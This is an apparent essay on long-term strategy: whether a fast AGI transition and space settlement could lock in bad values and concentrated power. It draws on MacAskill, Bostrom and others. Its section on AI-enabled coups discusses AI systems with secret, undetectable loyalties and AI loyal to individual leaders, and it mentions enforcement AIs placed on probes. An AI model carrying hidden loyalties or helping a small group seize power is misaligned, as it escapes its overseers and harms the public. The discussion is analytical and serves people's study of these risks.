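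Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and dust. Launch mass rises exponentially as efficiency falls. By their rocket equation, a fission engine half as efficient as they assume would make each probe about 300 times heavier, but the launches would still need less than a week of the Sun's output. The number of probes needed per galaxy also rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. With ten times as much dust, their formula gives hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed. They say that even leaving the local group of galaxies would then be problematic, although by the same formula the slower probes would need at most about a thousand launches per galaxy.

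Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way, and they concede that launching probes at other galaxies directly from the Sun may not be feasible. Settlers might first have to build staging posts roughly 10,000 light-years outside the galaxy. In that case, the people who controlled the first swarm could not claim the universe within hours, but they could still decide who built the staging posts and what instructions the builders carried.

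Neither estimate includes the time needed to invent the machines. Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-replicators and AI within the next few millennia, whereas MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Beckstead (2014) reviewed the obstacles to interstellar settlement, including its cost and slow returns, and leaned towards thinking it would eventually be possible, but this does not imply that it would happen within decades of AGI. If settlement were a thousand years away, people would have much longer to revise whatever they had agreed in a hurry.

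### Three ways of dividing the stars

Suppose three blocs exist when settlement becomes possible. One has the best launchers, another has the most money, and the third has most of the world's people. MacAskill considers several rules for sharing out star systems, and each would favour a different bloc.

If territory in space goes to whoever reaches it first, the bloc with the launchers takes nearly everything. Its lead might have lasted only a few years had everyone stayed on Earth, but a rival that catches up later finds the stars already occupied. The division of territory created by that early lead could last for billions of years.

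An auction of galaxies would favour the bloc with the most money. People could buy galaxies with fortunes made before or during the AI transition, and others could not easily win them back through later success in business, since the owners would never have to sell. Equal initial shares would not necessarily prevent this if people could sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an online post, objects to a published scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent property rights. The losers in that scenario are rich by 2026 standards. The post describes the scenario as an unusually good future overall but rejects this part of it as a default.

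The third bloc would do best if the parties negotiated shares by population. But they would have to decide whom to count, and a hurried decision that digital minds are property would leave those minds without a share. MacAskill also warns that a principled procedure can produce bad results if the principle is wrong.

Actual negotiations would also reflect power. In Nash bargaining, a standard model, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Let two powers divide a total of 1, and suppose each values every extra star equally. If the first would get a without a deal and the second would get b, the first power's share is

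(1 + a − b)/2.

If only the first power can reach the stars and it could take 90% of them without anyone's consent, then a is 0.9 and b is 0, so the first power gets 95%. If the second power could credibly threaten to destroy everything unless the two reached an agreement, both a and b would be 0, and each would get half. Jordan Stone, who writes about the risks of space settlement, doubts that such a threat would work. He argues that a weaker superpower could not convince anyone it would destroy itself over access to half of the galaxy.

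An early bargain could be fairer in some respects than a later one, even if the balance of power does not change. MacAskill's *Better Futures* series suggests that many people might be easy to satisfy now because a modest increase in wealth would give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, what they still want may take far more resources, leaving less room for compromise. People today also don't know what they would want after long reflection, which might make them more willing to accept a fair procedure.

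### Seizing the solar system first

A country or company could gain a decisive advantage within the solar system, before anyone divides the galaxies. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Hopkins, in *The Long Run Geopolitics of Space Settlements*, estimates that the solar system has enough material for artificial habitats with a million times Earth's land area. He runs the National Space Society, which campaigns for such settlements. Forethought argues that whoever took these unclaimed resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority and outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

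The Mercury scheme shows how this could happen. The collecting area grows from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres in 31 years, or on average nearly 500-fold every five years. A rival that started five years late and grew at the same pace would have about one five-hundredth of the leader's power for most of that time, and by the end the leader would have used up Mercury. On Earth, a competitor can often close a five-year gap by copying the leader's technology, but here the rival would still lack the material to build with.

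A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that all the economic power of Earth could not compete with a Dyson swarm, so the swarm's owner would control the future. Another commenter thought it very implausible that anyone could secretly build one with anything like present resources, and found the 31-year Mercury scheme even less plausible. Most of the technology does not exist. The commenter compared the gap between today's researchers and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant.

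The objection is strong against any plan that starts from today's industry, but weaker if AGI has already automated research and construction. Even then, the leader would be vulnerable at first, because rivals' weapons could reach a swarm that was still small, as well as the leader's people and factories on Earth. The leader could hold what it had taken only if rivals failed to act before it outgrew them. A short transition might make that failure more likely, since governments would have less time to notice the danger and agree on a response.

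### Whether star systems favour defenders

The distance between stars might protect whoever already owns a system. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move its forces across light-years, probably in view of the defender. The attacker could not aim at particular targets from home, because it would see only where they had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them at random. The defender could also surround its system with dust, which would devastate anything that hit it at close to the speed of light. It could also threaten to destroy its own resources if anyone attacked, leaving nothing worth conquering.

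Some of these defences depend on each other. A fleet launched from ten light-years away at 99% of light speed would arrive only about five weeks after the light from its launch. At half of light speed, the defender would have ten years' warning. Dust therefore helps partly by forcing attackers to travel slowly enough for the defender to prepare. The threat to destroy everything would deter only an attacker who wants the resources, not one who simply wants a rival gone.

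*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations around different stars, assumes that neither attack nor defence is ever certain to succeed. Some of the victims might survive a first strike in habitats in the outer reaches of their system, or on colony ships that had already left, and they could retaliate. An attacker might therefore hold back even if it expected to win. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that distant settlements might also have little to fight about, much as Bolivia and Bhutan stay at peace because they hardly interact.

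Defenders' advantage in space might not last. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill's argument requires the advantage to last until technological maturity, and nobody can yet know which side the final set of weapons would favour.

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that at the limits of technology, destruction will beat any defence. His main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. He gives it a 50% chance of being physically possible. He also worries about self-replicating machines built to hunt down civilisations. A single settlement could start such a disaster. If a billion settlements each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of doing so, a disaster would be more likely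 than not within 100,000 years. One commenter on the paper objected that civilisations could defend themselves against most of these threats, and that the rest rely on doubtful physics.

Stone's argument does not directly contradict MacAskill's, since a weapon that destroys a territory may be useless for taking it over. MacAskill points out that nuclear weapons are destructive but favour defenders, because even a much stronger country does not want to suffer a nuclear attack. If Stone is right, the first distribution of stars could still last until some disaster destroyed everything.

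Fear of such a disaster could also make an early arrangement harder to change. Stone suggests that a network of aligned superintelligences could watch the whole galaxy and stop anyone from preparing one. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a similar proposal to put an enforcement AI on every colonising probe, so that no colony can seize others' resources. The enforcers have to be local because of the distances, and they have to prevent violations because nobody could punish them afterwards. If they worked as well as the AI institutions described earlier, the settlers would live under whatever property rules the launching powers had written, even where attack was easy.

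A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast said that humanity will eventually be too spread out to coordinate. People might therefore want to decide beforehand on some things that should be true for all their descendants. This could protect later generations from tyranny or war, but it would create pressure to write permanent rules before the first probes left.

### Drift and selection between settlements

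The economist Robin Hanson has argued that settling space would change what the settlers value. If each colony sends ships only to nearby stars, the colonies that expand fastest will found the most new ones. After many generations, the frontier would belong to cultures that care about rapid expansion and leave few useful resources behind them, largely regardless of what the original planners valued.

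Armstrong and Sandberg reply that long-distance launches leave little room for this kind of selection. Once a probe is up to speed, reaching a far galaxy takes little more energy than reaching a near one, so probes need not hop between neighbouring stars. At the extreme, only two steps would separate the original culture from all its descendant colonies. They think this would make expansion easier to control centrally and help one civilisation keep the same motives everywhere.

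The reply works for the period of expansion, but the colonies would then exist for billions of years, and having few steps at the start would not stop them from drifting apart. Without enforcers or carefully preserved values, defence-dominance might even help them diverge, because a settlement that changed its laws would be hard for its neighbours to punish. MacAskill notes that ideas could still spread between territories that nobody can conquer, so defence-dominance alone would not amount to lock-in. It would protect the first distribution of property much better than it would protect a shared code of conduct, so hurried rules about who owns which stars could last even if those about digital minds did not.

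Selection could also happen before the first launch. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the keenest early colonisers to include total utilitarians, space enthusiasts and some religious groups, along with criminals or oppressed minorities trying to escape a dominant power. Because the universe is expanding, a group with a big enough head start could never be caught. A government that feared this might send "police probes" across most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the territory. That would put an early arrangement in force almost everywhere.

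Later generations might still be able to send corrections. MacAskill imagines each spacecraft building radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. But the expansion of the universe will eventually put the most distant colonies beyond the reach of signals from home. Those colonies would then have to rely on the instructions they already had, or on their own judgement.

### Alien civilisations

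Other civilisations could limit how far any human arrangement spreads. If they already hold distant galaxies, human settlers might have to stop at their border or lose territory to them. MacAskill argues that aliens might well settle this region if humanity did not. If he is right, humanity may have competitors at some point, though they could be very far away.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. The number is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half of light speed, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. We see no such visitors, which is some evidence that expanding civilisations are rare, but they admit that probes could already be here and hidden. If those probes were programmed to stop newcomers from expanding, a human plan to settle the galaxy might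 fail at the start.

*Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, another forum post, discusses a different explanation: a model in which advanced life appears very rarely at first and then much more often, so humanity may be among the first 1% of similar civilisations that will ever exist. Civilisations that expand early could prevent many later ones from arising. Aliens would then limit humanity's share of space less, and a poor arrangement that began on Earth could cover regions where other civilisations would otherwise have developed.

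Competition might also encourage haste. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even civilisations content to leave the universe empty might rush to claim it for fear that another would get there first. Human blocs could reason the same way about each other, with much better evidence that their rivals exist.

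## Why a faster transition could produce worse values and institutions

AGI could make rules permanent and space settlement could spread them, but this is an argument against haste only if there is reason to expect a short transition to produce worse rules than a long one.

A "faster" transition could mean that AGI arrives sooner, or that the period of change is shorter once it begins. The worry is mostly about a shorter period, which an earlier start might even lengthen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that quicker progress on AI software now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so the peak rate of change might be lower. So people who fear haste don't necessarily want AGI to come as late as possible.

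### Judgement and technology at different speeds

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political movements of the century from 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Someone would have flown nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925, and people would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. Thirty newly independent states would have written constitutions in a single year. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

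Faster technology causes trouble because some things don't speed up with it. If people had also thought, argued and held elections ten times as fast, the same history would have taken less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore restate the experiment with technology arriving at its real historical pace but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 13 days of negotiations over Cuba, wrote that if those involved had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one man's judgement about one crisis, but he was well placed to make it.

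AI would speed up some kinds of work much more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need mostly thought and computing power, so they could advance very quickly. Particle physics would speed up less because it needs huge machines, as would drug development because it needs trials on people. MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that an ideal study of how eating habits early in life affect lifespan would take about 70 years, however clever the researchers were.

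Terms of office and many treaty negotiations last for years. MacAskill expects companies to hand much of their work to AI fairly quickly and governments to be slower, partly because of procurement and data privacy rules. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit 24 hours a day, with members working in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would come close to meeting the need, and agreed that Congress would probably take too long to adopt the idea. So delays in adopting AI may be worst in the bodies that write the most important rules.

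Rules about digital minds show how hard the decisions could be. Legislators would have to define death for a being that can split into several copies or return from a backup, and decide how much the interests of a thousand nearly identical copies should count. If each copy had a vote, most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, observe that a democracy with such minds would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy influence by paying for more copies.

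The evidence legislators see might also mislead them. Companies that sell AI companions will want them to seem to have feelings, and companies that use AI as labour will want systems that deny having feelings, whether or not the systems have any. If Wei Dai is right that new technologies often raise philosophical questions, a short transition would raise many of them at once, and people have usually needed generations to settle such questions.

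MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that very rapid progress would create special problems and that people should prepare for them, not that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Speaking for himself, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects the pace to be too fast and recommends slowing it. He suggested that economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good rate.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, argues in a short post that care would be better than speed even if there were no chance of extinction. Its reason is that each generation of AI systems shapes the next, so the direction people take at the start may affect where they end up. For example, events might unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were a set of brain emulations than if it were a successor to GPT. People who push for maximum speed are in effect asking for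 the first future anyone can reach, when there may be much better ones.

Suppose the value of each possible future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Taking the first one gives an expected value of 0.5, and taking the best of three gives 0.75. This argument therefore depends on people being able to tell which future is best and having the power to choose it, because waiting and then picking one at random would still give an expected value of 0.5.

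### How fast the transition might be

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in ten years on estimates of AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. They estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continued until AI matched human researchers, AI research effort would then be growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort.

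More research effort brings diminishing returns, because the easier discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, a ten-million-fold increase in ten years. Even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But the 10,000-fold figure is an assumption, and if the real limit were the number of laboratories, a vast amount of extra thinking might add little.

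Progress could be faster still if AI systems improved AI software and the improved systems then did the same again. This feedback loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. If the first AI researchers doubled performance but their successors improved it only by a factor of 1.5, the speed-up would soon fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not. Their conservative scenario doesn't include one, so their main forecast could still hold without it, though the most extreme speeds would be ruled out.

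Research published in March 2025 reported that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. This trend doesn't measure how much AI's work improves the next generation of AI, so it can't show whether a self-sustaining loop has begun.

### Rules written in a hurry

Bostrom and colleagues warn that in a turbulent transition, governments may rush through badly designed regulations, and well-designed regulations may fail to keep up with events. They think the danger may be greater internationally, where institutions are weaker and good norms and policies usually take years or decades to work out. Some of the damage would be temporary, but they also mention a higher risk of worse long-term outcomes.

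A rushed rule can last because people build on it. Early technical protocols and laws about who is liable for online content still shape the internet. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Suppose a government hurriedly classifies all AI systems as property because it needs some rule about who pays when they cause damage. Companies then invest assuming that they own the systems outright. If researchers later find good evidence that some of the systems are conscious, reformers will face an industry that has far more money and far more to lose than when the government made the rule.

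An emergency could also lead to a world government. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the major powers might agree to strong global governance to manage explosive technological change. With no rival states, and with AI enforcing its constitution, such a government could last for an extremely long time.

Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless see a case for governance that can move fast. Events during the transition may leave no time for ordinary treaties, so they think it may be desirable for governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements. They also mention the alternative of slowing developments enough for ordinary decision-making to work. The risk of fast governance is that officials could impose bad rules as quickly as good ones. They could also repeal bad rules quickly, unless someone had already made repeal impossible.

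The examples are better evidence that early rules last than that hurried rules are bad. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appeared within about seven years. Their founders were in a hurry, and many people would say these institutions made the world better.

Countries can also replace interim rules if they plan to. Forethought says that Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. But if a century of progress arrived in a decade, nine years would contain roughly ninety years' worth of technological change. Interim rules that lasted as long as Intelsat's would govern nearly the whole transition, including any irreversible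 decisions people made in that time.

### Small leads and the concentration of power

Suppose two countries follow the same path of AI development, but one is six months behind the other. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/d).

If one country is six months ahead of another and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, and the other country might make up the difference with more money or more allies. At the 25-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort, the ratio is 5. If capability doubles every month, it is 64. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio keeps rising even though the gap is still six months.

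The calculation assumes that the follower stays six months behind. If the follower also caught up twelve times as fast, perhaps by stealing or copying the leader's software, the gap would shrink to two weeks and the factor would be 1.4 again. As with human judgement, the danger comes from the things that don't speed up. Chip factories take years to build, so a country without them may stay behind even after stealing the best software.

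A lead in capability is also temporary, because growth must eventually level off, and the follower can then catch up. The leader has to turn its lead into something more lasting before that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might buy up rare minerals and sites for power generation, file patents on an enormous scale, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, or use its influence to write international regulations in its favour.

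The same arithmetic applies within a country, where a small group might have access to a far better system than everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, assess the risk that such a group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Today even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. The authors think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They discuss three dangers:

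- Leaders could have AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to an institution.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect.
- A small group could have sole access to systems that excel at strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development.

Haste plausibly makes each of these worse. Sole access to the newest system gives a bigger advantage when that system is far ahead of the one everyone else has. If developers replace their systems every few weeks, inspectors have less time to look for hidden loyalties in each. A government that fears a rival may give weapons to AI systems before anyone has settled how those systems should respond to a possibly unconstitutional order from a president. But a patient plotter could exploit any of these weaknesses in a slow transition too. Forethought's suggested safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers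 and having more than one branch of government oversee it. A slower transition would help mainly if governments used the time to adopt such safeguards.

Awareness of the danger might not be enough to prevent it. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* described, without endorsing, a cynical outcome in which leaders who believe in the risk put their allies in charge of AI companies. These leaders might even speed up the race with China, so that anyone who does seize power is on their side.

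A fast transition could change who holds power, as well as how much they hold. Bostrom and colleagues call this "permutation", meaning that future wealth and influence depend less on who has them now. Cautious investors might miss most of the growth in a new technology because its value becomes clear too late, while a few people who gambled on it become enormously rich. This process would not select winners for good judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition may favour the unscrupulous. A country that takes shortcuts on safety, or gives digital workers no protection, may grow faster than a more careful country, which may then lower its standards to keep up.

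Bostrom and colleagues warn that rivalry could make AI developers reckless, citing a formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of a race between teams developing AI. In the model, each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. More teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger.

The model has little direct bearing on values. Its disaster is an accident with unsafe AI, whereas the argument about haste assumes that the AI is obedient. If the precautions are reinterpreted as care in choosing the rules that AI will enforce, the same incentives would lead the teams to take less care. But the model gives no reason to think that the rules would be very bad, or that they would last. It is also about rivalry rather than speed, and a single project with no rivals could finish much sooner than two hostile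 teams racing each other.

### Evidence from current chatbots

Values could also narrow without anyone seizing power. Developers train language models on what people write, people pick up some opinions from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones. It uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent, though not necessarily for as long as civilisation lasts.

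In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a new observation with some random error and tells the AI their updated belief. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence more than once.

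If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes more and more certain of a false answer. Otherwise it converges on the truth. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1. Each round of circulation multiplies the weight of old opinions by √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂). When this factor is above 1, random errors in the first few observations eventually outweigh everything people learn later. Haste could matter because, if people consulted the AI more often between observations, the group would settle on its error after seeing less evidence, although the threshold would not change.

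The result depends on nobody ever noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of humans, would counteract the effect, and that nobody yet knows the net result.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could see all their opinions. The copies discussed four contentious claims from Reddit, such as that population decline will be good for future generations. On each topic, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. The authority was also GPT-4.1 Nano, so the result may reflect how that model behaves more than how people do.

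For evidence about real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and several versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of the concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then looked for sudden changes of trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches, though some other measures gave less clear results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, neither of them on the main measure.

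Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are unsure what caused the drops. People's chatbot messages are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, and a year is too short to show that a change will last. The study gives some reason to suspect that AI can make people's concerns less varied without anyone intending it. It did not compare fast and slow adoption of AI, so it supports the case against haste only indirectly.

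### Whether AI could speed up moral reflection

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fields that advance mainly through reasoning to speed up most. Ethics is one of these fields, since it doesn't need particle accelerators or drug trials, so AI might also bring a century of moral progress in a few years. They take this possibility seriously. AI could check arguments, predict the effects of policies, and perhaps reason about ethics better than people do. They cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

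Producing moral arguments quickly is easier than knowing which are good. Mathematicians can check proofs, and forecasters can eventually check their predictions against events, but ethics has no comparable test. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might come to trust an AI's moral advice because it has done well on questions they can check. This trust may be reasonable, but it might not protect them from the kind of shared flaw in philosophical reasoning that Dai described.

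People would also have to act on the advice. Politicians often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology, and they could choose AI advisers that flatter them. Other people might respond to very persuasive AI by refusing to let any argument change their minds, which would block good advice as well as manipulation. Some people would understand the advice and not care, just as many consumers know how factory farms treat animals and still buy the meat.

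An AI that can help someone take over a government might arrive before one that can give wise moral advice, or before anyone trusts such advice. If the takeover succeeds, the people who carried it out will control the wiser system when it comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think people can leave some problems, such as how to handle nanotechnology, to aligned superintelligence, but must prepare for others before it arrives. They also think getting good AI advice even a few months earlier could be enormously useful.

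If AI improved moral judgement as quickly as it improved everything else, and people listened to its advice, haste would harm the quality of decisions much less. Concentration of power would still be a problem, because good advice does not make a weak country strong, and a dictator can ignore it.

### Whether people would use the extra time

A longer transition might be no more thoughtful than a short one if people remain as inattentive as they are now. MacAskill complained to 80,000 Hours that people don't know what is coming, and said the world would act very differently if it took seriously even a significant chance of an intelligence explosion.

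History offers some support for this objection. The false story that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries, even though people had ample time to examine it. Industrial animal farming spread over decades without an intelligence explosion. Fascism lost much of its influence within a generation, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that it was defeated by war rather than argument.

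Still, slow moral correction can be a reason to want more time. Suppose a society holds a mistaken moral view and has an even chance of correcting it within 50 years, with the same chance each year. The chance of correcting the mistake before it becomes permanent is about 4% if the transition takes three years and 50% if it takes 50 years. But societies can also abandon correct views. If they do so as often as they correct mistaken ones, a longer transition will change which mistakes become permanent but not how many.

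The case for more time therefore depends on people improving their values more often than they corrupt them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the last century, despite its chaos and tragedy, left people richer, freer and more knowledgeable. That is mildly encouraging, but it is only one century, and the people judging it hold the values it produced.

The value of an extra year also depends on when it comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that while nobody knows who will lead in AI, the US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has little reason to share. Within a country, the people who stand to gain from AI will resist limits on their power more strongly as they realise that they stand to gain. A year of delay at that stage might give them more time to organise, whereas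 an extra year earlier could be used to reach an agreement before anyone has a strong reason to oppose it.

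## How much futures without extinction differ in value

A hurried transition could concentrate power in a few hands and make bad rules permanent, but the loss would be small if nearly every civilisation that survives ends up about equally good. In that case, people who want advanced AI soon would need to worry about little besides catastrophe.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom's advice to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", known as Maxipok, treats all outcomes without an existential catastrophe alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* identifies the main assumption that would justify this, and calls it Dichotomy. Under this assumption, the value of the future will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other very high, whatever anyone does. Given Dichotomy, Maxipok follows if people can change the chance of landing in the low cluster, and if differences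 within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two.

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If every surviving civilisation ends up between 98 and 100, even the worst rules set in haste would reduce the future's value by only 2 points, about the same expected loss as a rise of two percentage points in the risk of extinction. If surviving civilisations can end up anywhere between 0 and 100, bad rules could be nearly as bad as extinction.

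Dichotomy looks doubtful at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could do enormous good, enormous harm or anything in between. But there are some serious arguments for it.

### Whether societies converge on good values

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes Bostrom's remark about civilisations approaching the best track to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. It compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures only objects that come close enough. On this view, people would eventually notice that the hurried rules about digital minds were wrong and change them.

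The article replies that knowing what is good may not be enough, because a dictator might find out and not care. If moral beliefs do motivate people strongly, the dictator might refuse to hear the arguments so that their goals don't change. Cultural evolution could also push every society towards the same form, but people who understood the pressure could work together to resist it.

Past moral progress gives some reason for optimism. Over a few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, and most remaining dictatorships now claim to be democratic. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this trend will continue until societies reach the right values. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win wars, or because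 industrial economies reward such values. Neither cause is guaranteed to last once human labour has no economic value. Pressure to conform also produces agreement. In 1890, after a long campaign by the US government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation forbidding it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many of the groups that won rights had also campaigned for them, but chickens cannot campaign, and a company could design digital minds that never complain about how they are treated.

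People today agree about a good deal, but often because the same things serve many different goals. A hedonist, who thinks only the quality of experience matters, and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both build hospitals. If they could design new kinds of beings, the hedonist might fill a galaxy with minds in constant, featureless bliss, and the other person might see almost no value in that.

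MacAskill and Moorhouse also picture moral reflection as a random walk through a space of possible views. If two people start at the same point, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model leaves out any argument strong enough to move everyone in the same direction. Whether such arguments exist is the point in dispute, so the model cannot show that reflection drives people apart. It does illustrate why agreement among people who have reflected very little is weak evidence about what they would think after a million years.

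### What very rich people would pay for

Even fairly selfish people might spend most of their money on moral aims if they became rich enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. The function f flattens out as x grows, since a tenth house adds less than a first, while g keeps rising in proportion to y. For example, let f(x) be 1,000 ln x and g(y) be y. An extra unit of money then adds 1,000/x if they spend it on themselves and 1 if they spend it on moral aims, so they keep the first 1,000 units and give away the rest. With 1,000 units they give nothing, and with a million they give 99.9%. If the AI transition makes people millions of times richer, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of the universe's resources.

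*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that most resources will probably go towards the desires that are slowest to be satisfied, but these need not be moral ones. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies for its own sake. If many people each want to be the richest, their demand for wealth has no limit. People can also be mistaken about morality. Someone who sincerely wanted to do good might fill a thousand galaxies with temples to their god, which would waste nearly all of those resources if temples have little value.

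The behaviour of today's billionaires is only slight evidence of what far richer people would do with their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But they reinvest much of their income, and gifts may make up 20–50% of what they spend. Some may give away the rest later, and all of them are poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy.

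Generous people might also come to own a larger share of the world. Someone who cares about future generations has a reason to save where others would spend, and over a long period savers grow richer. However, patient people can have selfish or misguided aims too. If people divide up space within a few years of AGI, savers will not have had time to grow richer, so haste would weaken one process that might otherwise improve the values of those in control.

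### Whether value has a low ceiling

Convergence would matter less if any reasonably good civilisation were already close to the maximum. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of bounded total utilitarianism. Let vᵢ(o) be the well-being of person i in outcome o, or zero if that person never exists. The value of the outcome is

V(o) = f(Σ vᵢ(o)),

where f always rises as total well-being rises but never passes a ceiling. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose ceiling is 1. Two units of well-being then give a value of 0.96, so even an endlessly larger civilisation could add only another 0.04. Hurried rules that halved the well-being of a civilisation with a million units would make almost no difference to its value.

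The article supports the idea of a ceiling with a case called "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They belong to many different cultures, science continues to advance, and bargaining has replaced war. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would say this world has much of the value any world could have.

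Denying this has strange consequences. Philosophers often compare the value of futures using gambles. One future is more than ten times as good as another if a 10% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the second. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online discussion, MacAskill imagined a utopia that never leaves the solar system, though some 10²² stars are within reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, this utopia has less than one part in 10²² of the value available. A one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guarantee of the utopia. MacAskill found this the most troubling problem with classical utilitarianism.

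The ceiling on value would have to be in quite a narrow range to justify Maxipok. If it is too high, most surviving civilisations will be far below it. If it is so low that the world is already near it, a vast future would add little value, so there is little to gain from avoiding extinction for its sake.

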